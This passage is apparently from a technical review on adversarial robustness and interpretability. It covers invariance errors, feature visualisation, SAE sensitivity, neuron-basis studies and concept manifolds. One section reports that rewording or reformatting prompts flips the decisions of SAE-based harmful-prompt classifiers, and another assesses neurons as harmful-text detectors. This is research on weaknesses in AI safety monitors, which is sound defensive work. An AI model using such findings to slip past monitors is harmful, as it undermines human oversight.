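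#### The training loss and a proposed remedy

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If one clue identifies the label throughout the training data, a network can make this loss very small without using any other clue. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the nuisance variables contained many unused clues. A second classifier given only these variables misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the logits.

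Their explanation uses mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. Since the network loses nothing,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

Cross-entropy training increases the first term. Once the logits z_s determine the label, the second term is zero because z_n adds no further information about it. But the label may still be predictable from z_n alone, and an attacker can then make z_s and z_n indicate different labels.

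The proposed remedy, independence cross-entropy, trains a second classifier to predict the label from z_n while training the main network to make that classifier fail. Jacobsen and colleagues proved that if z_n has no information about the label, the logits keep all the information about the label that the input contains. This holds even when the data change, provided the change does not make z_n informative about the label, either alone or in combination with the logits.

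With this loss, swapping nuisance variables between MNIST digits changed the handwriting style but not the digit. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, while the error from the logits stayed at 0.38%. Random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time, so z_n still held a good deal of information about the digit and the theorem's condition was not met. In a harder test, an extra pixel identified each digit during training but was absent during testing. The same architecture misclassified 57.1% of the new digits after ordinary training and 34.7% with the new loss, a large improvement but still a high error rate for a task people would find easy.

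### The trade-off on handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues asked whether protecting a network from sensitivity errors makes invariance errors worse. They used MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only image dataset on which networks could withstand sizeable perturbations. For each digit, a program searched for a similar-looking digit of another class and blended the original towards it, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One team member also altered 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results.

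One of the tested networks had a mathematical certificate guaranteeing that, for 87% of test digits, it would keep the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the automatically generated examples (the paper's detailed results give 63%) and on only 12% of the hand-made ones.

These percentages depend heavily on how skillfully the edits were made. People gave a new label to 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a network that always kept the original label would agree with them on 63% and 12%, almost exactly the rates for this network. The certificate guaranteed many of the errors, because a network that cannot change its answer within the radius must be wrong whenever an edit that small changes the digit.

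Before blaming the defences, we need to compare them with ordinary training. On automatically generated examples that had changed people's labels, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a network known for its robustness, agreed 8% of the time. When the team trained the same architecture against increasingly large perturbations, its agreement with people fell. The size of the gap is less certain. For edits that changed only a few pixels, the undefended network scored 80% in the 2020 paper, well above every robust network, but the baseline in the 2019 paper scored 54%, slightly below two of the robust networks.

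Networks that ignore the strokes defining a digit can still do well on ordinary tests, because datasets contain other features that predict the class and are hard to change. In a simplified example from Tramèr and colleagues, each input has two features. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign gives the true class. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign nearly always matches the class in a tidied-up dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature keeps the same prediction under any change smaller than 1, even though changing the first feature by just over 0.5 can change the true class.

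These findings concern final labels. For logits, Tramèr and colleagues cite an opposite finding by Engstrom and others, who struggled to make inputs from different classes produce nearly the same logits in robust networks. A defence can therefore make a network's decisions too invariant without making its internal representations too invariant.

### Later evidence from photographs

MNIST is a simple dataset, and 0.4 is a large change to a pixel. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found a related problem on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They used the standard limit of 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label, and in 39% of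 those, most of the human reviewers made the same mistake as the network.

In these cases the network's answer changed when people's answers did, so it made no invariance error. But the benchmark counts its answers as failures, and training on such images would train a network to ignore a visible change of class. The panel was tiny, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports that attacks within the 8/255 limit "not infrequently" changed what people saw.

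Other results suggest that the two errors can shrink together. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, these images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along only 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, those whose images varied along fewer dimensions withstood small perturbations better.

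This is compatible with the trade-off on digits, because Salvatore and colleagues searched all of pixel space, while Tramèr and colleagues edited real digits within a fixed radius. Robust training might stop a network from classifying noise as a cat and also make it ignore small but important changes to real cats. The pattern may also be partly due to the 90% cut-off, since robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even on photographs they classify correctly. The figure of 10 to 20 describes the photographs in the dataset, but people would also recognise many noisy or distorted cats.

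The newest test compares class boundaries directly. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each labeled differently by two of four robust ImageNet classifiers, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of the answers, but their average had to be about 50% because every answer matches exactly one classifier in the pair. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the images, are more informative. They matched 67.3% of answers on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants. The experiment shows that classifiers can pass small-perturbation tests and still often disagree with people, though it doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

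Researchers have also looked for excess invariance in graph, image-text and language models. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) uses synthetic graphs for which the best possible classifier is known, and calculates what share of a model's measured robustness extends past the point where the correct label changes. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests whether image-text models are stable under paraphrases but sensitive to a changed object, colour or count. Models in the SigLIP family sometimes scored the altered caption higher than the correct one. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), some language models kept their original answer to a logic problem after an edit that changed the correct answer.

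### What certificates and heatmaps leave out

A certificate proves that f is locally invariant, but whether that invariance is excessive also depends on O, which is not part of the proof. The same proof covers both a few specks of dust and the stroke that turns a 3 into an 8. It also does not establish how the network behaves on inputs further away.

Attributions don't contain O either. If a network keeps answering "3" when someone adds that stroke, an accurate attribution for its label should give the stroke little or no importance. A reader could spot the mistake only by knowing that the stroke matters and thinking to check pixels that are blank in the original.

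Changing z_n alone has no effect on the invertible classifier's logits at any image, and the Jacobian correctly identifies the corresponding directions as null. Following one of these directions might lead to a slightly different cup or to a dog. It would be difficult to tell which from the local derivatives of the logits, because they are zero in both cases.

Heatmaps are not a dependable guide to invariance, even after robust training. According to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), robust training tends to make them sparser and steadier when noise is added to the input, but they can still fluctuate when the logits barely change.

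### Could better distances or training objectives help?

The trade-off is avoidable in principle, since a network that agreed with people on every image would make neither error. It comes from requiring stability over a badly chosen region. The proof about aligned distances rules out an easy way to find a perfect distance, but an imperfect one can still be better than comparing pixels.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) pursue this idea in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They test it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16/255, which can make a frog look partly like a deer. Standard training still trains the network to answer "frog". Their method requires a stable prediction only for changes that are small according to LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, and allows the prediction to shift partway for changes likely to alter the class. The resulting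 networks outperformed earlier defences at both 8/255 and 16/255.

However, Addepalli and colleagues used the network's own predictions in place of human labels, and their main measures did not include whether the network responded correctly when the class really changed. They also found that LPIPS, a learned distance, distinguished the two kinds of change only when computed with a network trained to be robust, not with an ordinary one. A learned distance has its own invariances, which may be the wrong ones.

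Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, measured both errors on MNIST, using the hand-made digits from 2020 to test for invariance errors:

| Training | Correct on ordinary digits | Correct on sensitivity-based examples | Correct on invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
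| Against sensitivity errors | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training against both errors at once gave a better balance, but on each kind of example the resulting network did worse than the best network for that kind. With only 100 test images of each kind, the exact differences are uncertain. The method also needed people to label the 500 invariance-based training examples. When Rauter and colleagues instead retrained the standard network with labels from the program that made the examples, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9%.

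## Does knowing what activates a feature tell us what it ignores?

A feature-level explanation starts with a neuron or an SAE feature, whereas robustness tests and heatmaps start with an input. To label a neuron or feature, analysts usually run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate it most. If a neuron's top 20 photographs all show cup handles, the analysts label it "handles".

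Let a(x) be the neuron's activation on input x, and let t be the level at or above which we count it as active. The label should describe the whole set {x : a(x) ≥ t}. The 20 photographs belong to this set, but if the neuron is active on 2% of a million photographs, the set contains 19,980 others, which might include door knockers and ears. The neuron might also stay inactive for handles against a dark background. No collection of activating images would show this, because it would not include those handles.

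Both gaps concern invariance. If ears activate the neuron as strongly as handles do, the neuron is invariant to the difference between them. If a dark background switches it off, it is not invariant to the background, although its label implies that it is.

### What one preferred image leaves out

A photograph contains many things, so it is often unclear which of them activates a neuron. Feature visualisation avoids this problem by synthesising an image that strongly activates the neuron, called its "most exciting image". A program starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. Unconstrained searches often end in patterns that look like adversarial noise, so researchers penalise unnatural images or search only among the outputs of an image generator.

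*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) uses two kinds of brain cell to show what such an image leaves out. Simple cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a certain width and angle in a certain position. Complex cells respond to the same kind of stripes wherever the light and dark bands fall. A standard model of a complex cell passes the image through two striped filters, offset by a quarter of a cycle, and adds the squares of their outputs. Stripes shifted by a phase φ give outputs of cos φ and sin φ, so the response is cos²φ + sin²φ = 1 for every shift. This is the circle function x² + y² again, with filter outputs in place of coordinates.

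Real cells are probably less regular. In a more realistic model, which pools several simple cells, the response stays above 80% of its maximum for every shift but has a single peak. Maximising the activation finds that peak and produces one patch of stripes. Doing this for a simple cell also produces one patch of stripes, so the two visualisations look alike even though only the pooled model ignores the position of the stripes. Starting the search from different random images helps only a little. When Cadena and colleagues ran six searches on the more realistic model, four produced the same best image.

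### Searching for images that differ

Their alternative is to optimise a batch of images together. For images x₁, …, xₙ, they maximise

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term rewards strong activation. The second uses P(xᵢ), the probability of the image under a model of natural images, to discourage noise. The last term rewards distance between the two most similar images in the batch. Average distance would be a worse target because it can be high even if the batch is just three copies each of two images. The constants α and λ set the weight of each term, and Cadena and colleagues choose the largest λ that keeps the average activation above a set share of its maximum. With this threshold at 80%, the six images for the complex cell spread out evenly over the possible shifts.

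They then applied the method to the early layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, with the share set at 90%. In one layer of 256 neurons, it moved the closest two images in each batch between two and 100 times further apart while lowering the activation by at most 10%. The increase in distance was much smaller in a network with the same architecture and random weights, so most of this invariance came from training. One neuron responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the position and angle of the lines. Another responded to a circular shape in the lower half of its field of view, in various sizes and colours.

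ResNet50 was trained on the same photographs and classifies them about as accurately, but far fewer neurons in its early layers ignore position the way the grid neuron does. According to Cadena and colleagues, ordinary feature visualisation would not have revealed this difference.

The distance d compares activations in the preceding layer, so two images that produce the same activations there count as identical, however different they look. The batch can therefore reveal invariances that a neuron adds, but not those already present in earlier layers. It also doesn't show how the neuron responds to images between those in the batch. When Cadena and colleagues averaged pairs of images pixel by pixel, the averages still strongly activated neurons that detect shapes, but activated texture neurons, such as the grid neuron, much less.

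### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, take the search to the end of the network, where each neuron gives the score for one class, such as "cup". Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, needs no gradients, so experimenters could in principle use it on living neurons. It starts from a reference image x₀, usually the target neuron's most exciting image, and has two objectives:

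- **Stretch:** make ‖Φₖ(x) − Φₖ(x₀)‖ as large as possible, where Φₖ gives the activations at an earlier stage k, or simply the pixels.
- **Squeeze:** make |a(x) − a(x₀)| as small as possible.

The search then repeats three steps. An evolutionary algorithm proposes a batch of codes, each a list of 4,096 numbers, and a generator trained on natural images turns each code into a picture. The network processes the pictures, and each one receives a score for both objectives. The algorithm then ranks the pictures and uses the ranking to propose better codes. One picture ranks above another if it does at least as well on both objectives and better on one, so nobody has to decide in advance how to weigh activation against distance. Reversing the objectives turns the method into a search for sensitivity-based adversarial examples.

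Tausani and colleagues tested 77 class neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet50. With distance measured in pixels, on average the invariant images ended up 271 units from the reference and the neurons' activation fell by 34%. For comparison, an all-black and an all-white image are 388 units apart, and the median distance between ImageNet photographs is well below 271.

They call this drop minor, and it is small compared with the effects of other changes. The adversarial version of the search lowered the activation by 111%, to below zero, at a distance of only 72. Extreme rotations, shifts and changes of scale also lowered it substantially more than the invariant search did, without moving the image as far. But the 34% drop is more than three times what Cadena and colleagues allowed in VGG-19. Whether the network would still output "cup" also depends on the scores of the other classes.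 These pictures probably lie near the edge of what each neuron tolerates, which is weak grounds for placing them in the same equivalence class as the reference.

#### Brightness, texture and pose

The kind of change the search found depended on where it measured distance. When it measured distance in pixels, the pictures differed from the reference mainly in brightness and contrast. At a middle layer, they differed mainly in texture and colour. At a late layer, the viewpoint tended to change, or several copies of the object appeared. These labels are rough, since the pixel search also changed the size of objects, but the groups are distinct enough that a simple classifier, given a few dozen summary values for each picture, could identify which of the three stages the search had used more than 80% of the time.

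All three groups belong to the same neurons, so none of them is the complete invariance. Changing the brightness is presumably an efficient way to move an image far in pixel space, because it alters every pixel, while turning the object has more effect on a late layer. Measuring distance in another space might reveal yet another kind of change. The generator also limits the search, because it tends to produce natural-looking pictures and can miss strange ones that would also activate the neuron.

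#### What people recognised

Twenty-five people then sorted pictures into 12 categories. The invariant pictures in this test used photographs as references and came from both the adversarially trained ResNet50 and a standard one.

People recognised the images that most strongly activated the adversarially trained network about as well as they recognised photographs. Alone, these images suggest that the network represents a cup much as we do. Its invariant pictures are weaker evidence of that match. People recognised them best when the search had used pixel distance, and less well when it had used deeper layers. The standard network showed the opposite trend, and its late-layer pictures were the easiest to recognise. The adversarially trained network's pictures were still more recognisable at every stage, but the gap shrank with depth.

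Whether adversarial training spoils a network's invariances to pose and other high-level changes may depend on the perturbations used. The network in this test was trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Tausani and colleagues also examined a ResNet50 trained against perturbations with a limit on each pixel. Other networks, used as judges in place of people, recognised this ResNet50's late-layer pictures at least about as well as its pixel-distance pictures.

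### Texts that should activate a feature but do not

The image searches find unexpected inputs that activate a neuron, but analysts of language models often worry more about expected inputs that fail to activate a feature. An auditor who finds an SAE feature for harmful requests cannot confirm from its activating examples that it activates on all harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure this gap in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

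For each feature, they collected 15 snippets of text that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini, a language model, to write ten more like them. The sensitivity score is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a written description of the feature, because a vague description could lead to irrelevant texts and make a good feature look unreliable.

Their main test used a dictionary of about a million features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of the 2,061 features they scored, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning a language model could predict where the feature activates from a short description of it. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, including 23 with at most 0.2.

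Some generated texts may have failed to activate the feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, human annotators compared texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated to the examples.

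The 82 features are 6% of the total, so a clear label usually came with reasonable sensitivity. But an auditor can't easily identify the exceptions from their labels, because the correlation between the interpretability and sensitivity scores was only 0.24. The 6% may not apply to the rest of the dictionary, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare to supply 15 snippets and features that often failed to activate on shortened text. These two rules removed 79% of features at this dictionary size.

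Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven SAE designs compared at smaller scales, including one designed to fix other problems of large dictionaries. Larger dictionaries generally reconstruct activations better and get higher interpretability scores, so an analyst who tracked only those measures would see steady improvement.

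#### Feature absorption

One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which Tian and colleagues credit to Chanin and others. It occurs when one concept includes another, as mathematics includes algebra. Suppose a network's activation vector for algebra texts is m + g, where m is a direction shared by all mathematical texts and g is specific to algebra. An SAE could reconstruct this vector with two features, one for m and one for g, or with a single algebra feature that points along m + g. Training favors the second solution because it needs only one active feature. The "mathematics" feature then activates on geometry and calculus but not on algebra.

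The network's activations still contain m when the input is about algebra. The gap is in the dictionary, so an inactive SAE feature is weak evidence that the network has ignored something or treats algebra as a separate subject. Larger dictionaries have room for more specialised features, which may partly explain why sensitivity falls with size. Gaps can also appear when several features each cover part of a curved set of activations.

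### The same request in a different wrapper

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) measured how SAE features change when a language model gets the same question with an irrelevant sentence in front of it or in a different format. They altered 1,000 prompts in six ways, some of which changed the surrounding context or format and some only the punctuation or a few words. They then recorded the features in 27 SAEs for eight language models, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1.

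Some features will change by chance, so Mei and Ma devised a rule to pick out changes that recur. For the basic rule, they compare the original prompt with five altered versions. A feature qualifies if its activation moves by more than a set threshold, in the same direction, in at least four of the five. They then keep the qualifiers with the largest average change. On new versions of the prompts, these features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features that had also changed a lot. In every SAE, changes to context and format had larger recurring effects than small edits.

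Many features are therefore sensitive to packaging that leaves the request itself unchanged. To find out whether this matters for a later computation, Mei and Ma trained two linear safety classifiers to detect harmful prompts from SAE features. One used features of Gemma 3 4B and the other used features of Llama 3.1 8B. They then froze the classifiers and altered the prompts. A linear classifier multiplies each feature's activation a_f by a weight w_f and adds up the results, so its change in score splits exactly into one part for each feature:

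change in score = Σ w_f × (change in a_f).

Between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions changed. For a typical prompt, the rule selected about 20 features, and resetting them to their original values inside the classifier corrected about 72% of the errors. On average, each selected feature contributed about twice as much to the change in score as the features with the largest weights. An analyst who looked only at the weights would have missed many of the features responsible.

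Yet the size of the feature changes was only weakly related to how far the score moved towards a wrong answer. Under the formula, if two features have equal weights and one rises by 2 while the other falls by 2, the score does not change. A classifier can therefore be invariant to a change of format even if none of its features is. Because these classifiers were added to the language models, the experiment does not show whether the models' own answers changed.

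### The case for single neurons

Absorption is a flaw of SAEs, not necessarily of single features in general. An SAE feature is an approximation learned by a second network, while a neuron is part of the network being studied. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things, but several studies from 2026 argue that this impression was largely wrong. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of an SAE.

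*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the boldest version of the argument. Its main estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% of these have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The figures depend on how one treats weak activations. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

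Cammarata thinks that when a neuron seems to have a second function, that function usually developed from the first. One neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

A companion paper provides more systematic evidence from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons have a single role or one role that far outweighs the rest. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers to zero raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, between random text and passages that activate a neuron.

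In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This differs from Cammarata's claim, because a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still contribute only one concept each time. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel.

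### Does knowing the job settle the invariance?

The "John" neuron shows how much it can help to know a neuron's role. The two prompts have little in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Once we know what the neuron contributes, it makes sense that both prompts activate it. Lists of activating examples would probably have made the neuron seem to respond to unrelated things.

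Knowing a neuron's main job helps us explain responses we have seen more than it helps us predict which other inputs the neuron will treat alike. Someone who knew that a neuron detects "diy" could make sense of its response to "do it yourself" after seeing it, but would have to guess how it responds to "home improvement". "One main job" means that the inputs we have seen activate the neuron for a common reason, but that doesn't tell us how far the reason extends.

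Testing a description against random text doesn't establish what a neuron ignores either. Tigges and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado could still do very well on random passages, because few of them are about tornadoes. A stricter test of what the neuron ignores would include near misses, such as passages about Utah, and passages that refer to Colorado in unusual ways. Tigges and colleagues also used their descriptions to write texts that activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (word fragments). This is impressive evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but these texts are also just examples of inputs that suffice to activate the neuron.

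A practical test is whether a neuron used to detect harmful text catches it however it is worded. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by what activates them and used them as detectors. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, so they ignore some differences in wording. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which suggests that what they detect only roughly matches the category of harmful text. Tian and colleagues propose extending their sensitivity test to neurons, which would measure such gaps more directly.

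Even a perfect description of one neuron is not enough to determine what a whole layer ignores. A car neuron might respond equally to red and blue cars, but the layer still distinguishes them if a neighbouring neuron responds differently to the two colours. How features are divided among neurons can also vary with the size of the network. When Cammarata trained image classifiers of different sizes, a single neuron in a small network covered many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. Neurons labelled "car" would therefore have different invariances in different networks.

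To establish that a layer is invariant to some change, an analyst would have to show that none of its neurons responds appreciably to that change. In the pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Even if each of those neurons had a single clear function, reading their descriptions one at a time would be a slow way to find out which inputs the model treats as the same.

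## Why can a concept's structure be invisible in any single feature?

A feature's label describes one coordinate of a representation, but some concepts take several coordinates to represent. In several language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Suppose the circle has radius 1, the days are evenly spaced, and one feature is the direction from the centre towards Monday. Its value for each day is the cosine of that day's angle from Monday: 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. Someone who read only this feature might conclude that the network treats Tuesday and Sunday alike. The two days have different values on a perpendicular coordinate, but neither coordinate alone shows that the days form a cycle.

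### From directions to concept manifolds

SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) says this hypothesis has historically consisted of two claims: every concept lies along its own line in activation space, and each activation vector is a sum of a few such concepts. An SAE's decoder computes this sum, c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …, with one direction dᵢ for each concept. The paper disputes the claim about lines but keeps the claim about sums.

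"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two small open models. To distinguish such a circle from two ordinary features side by side, the paper defines a multi-dimensional feature as reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first case. Dog breeds are close to the second, since a text that names one breed usually doesn't name another. The weekday circle fits neither case because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both coordinates are non-zero for most days.

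In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) generalise the linear representation hypothesis by replacing lines with concept manifolds. They model an activation vector as a sum, a = m₁ + m₂ + …, where each mᵢ is a point on a different manifold and only a few manifolds contribute at a time. The vector for "a warm Tuesday" might be a point on a temperature curve plus a point on the weekday circle. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They use the model to make their questions precise and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

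A manifold can occupy more dimensions than it takes to specify a position on it. A single angle specifies a position on a circle, but the circle occupies two dimensions. A single number also specifies a position on a helix, which occupies three.

### Capturing a circle or tiling it

An SAE could give the weekday circle two features that act as coordinates and use them for every day. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. An SAE captures a manifold M with precision ε if there is a fixed group S of features, no larger than the number of dimensions M occupies, such that

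‖m − Σ cᵢ(m)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point m on M, summing over the features i in S.

An SAE with a separate feature for each day does not meet this definition, even if it reconstructs every day perfectly, because it uses seven features for two dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. Each feature responds to one stretch of the manifold, much as a place cell in an animal's brain responds to one part of a room. Tiles can be neat or messy:

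| Arrangement | Features for the weekday circle | Which features are active together |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Two coordinates | Both, for every day |
| Shattering (neat tiling) | One for each day | Hardly any |
| Dilution (messy tiling) | Many that overlap, such as "Monday", "weekend" and "start of the week" | Some pairs, while other pairs exclude each other |

They also prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Suppose that M occupies k dimensions, that k directions in the dictionary span exactly those dimensions, and that the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. If the SAE reconstructs every point of M with an error of at most λ, then an idealised procedure for choosing the coefficients captures M with an error at most proportional to λ.

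These conditions are hard to meet. For a circle, the limit on the cosine is 1/3, so any two directions must be more than 70° apart. A dictionary that tiles the circle with one feature for each day of the week fails this condition, because neighbouring features would be only 51° apart. The theorem also assumes that suitable directions exist, but training may not find them. Finally, the idealised procedure can use negative coefficients, which ordinary SAE encoders cannot produce. Without them, two features can reach less than half of a circle around the origin.

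#### A test with known shapes

To see which arrangement training produces, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices. They made six variants of each and placed the resulting 48 manifolds at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained SAEs with 512 features, varying the number K that could be active at once from 3 to 25. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they chose the few features that best matched the manifold's dimensions and calculated how much of its variance those features alone could reconstruct.

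With the smallest K, the SAEs scattered each manifold across features that also represented unrelated manifolds. With a somewhat larger K, a compact group of features spanned each manifold. With the largest K, the SAEs diluted each manifold across many redundant features that were active at every point.

The best value of K is hard to predict. Capture scores peaked near K = 4, even though four of these manifolds together occupy about ten dimensions on average. The groups were easiest to recover from patterns of joint activity when K was between about 8 and 16. For a real network, nobody knows how many manifolds contribute to an activation vector or how many dimensions they occupy.

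### Diluted manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. They collected activations for nine concepts, including temperature, age, colour and text formality. The activations for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, and those for years lay along a helix. The team trained SAEs of five designs on one of the model's middle layers and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in its activations.

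None of the designs captured the manifolds compactly. Explained variance levelled off only when the number of features was well above the number of dimensions that each manifold occupies. For calendar years, many features responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" could be accurate without showing that 1987 lies between 1986 and 1988.

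#### Regrouping the features

To find features that belong to the same manifold, Engels and colleagues link features whose directions are similar and treat each connected set as a candidate. They found the weekday circle this way. Monday's feature can be connected to Thursday's through Tuesday's and Wednesday's, even though Monday and Thursday lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. But two features that capture a circle can be at right angles to each other, and then this method does not link them.

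Bhalla and colleagues look at which features are active together instead. They set sᵢ to 1 when feature i is active and to −1 when it isn't, then fit the Ising model, a formula that physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly features i and j go together after accounting for all the others. A large positive J suggests that two features jointly span a manifold. A large negative J can also suggest this, because features that tile the same circle tend to exclude each other. The method therefore groups features by the absolute value of J.

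In a small test, the team took the three best features for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. J values separated these nine features cleanly by concept, as did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation did not separate them cleanly. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered temperature, colour and political bias, along with a previously undescribed manifold for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as a workaround. Dilution mixes positive and negative J values within one manifold, which blurs the groups.

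### Is the weekday circle continuous, and does the model use it?

A smooth curve can be drawn through any seven points. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the positions between weekdays on a circle of activations are meaningful in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved a weekday's activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured how the output changed. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The Jacobian was smallest along seven spokes, one through each day, so the model is least sensitive to small movements there.

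Researchers have looked for inputs whose activations land between two weekdays on the circle. Clock times moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days mainly moved the activation toward or away from the circle's centre. In 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text, the weekdays still formed seven clusters.

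The evidence therefore favours seven separate states in a circular order. One feature per day describes this concept more faithfully than the word "tiling" suggests, although it omits the order. Bhalla and colleagues saw the model's predictions change smoothly as they moved between days, but they intervened at a later layer. Gupta and colleagues also got smoother changes when they intervened close to the output, which may partly explain the difference.

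Studies differ on whether models compute with the circle. Engels and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for arithmetic with days and months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different procedure in Llama 3.1 8B. Asked which month is six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, using neurons that also do ordinary addition, and later converts 14 to February. When the team copied the intermediate result into a plain addition problem, the model produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

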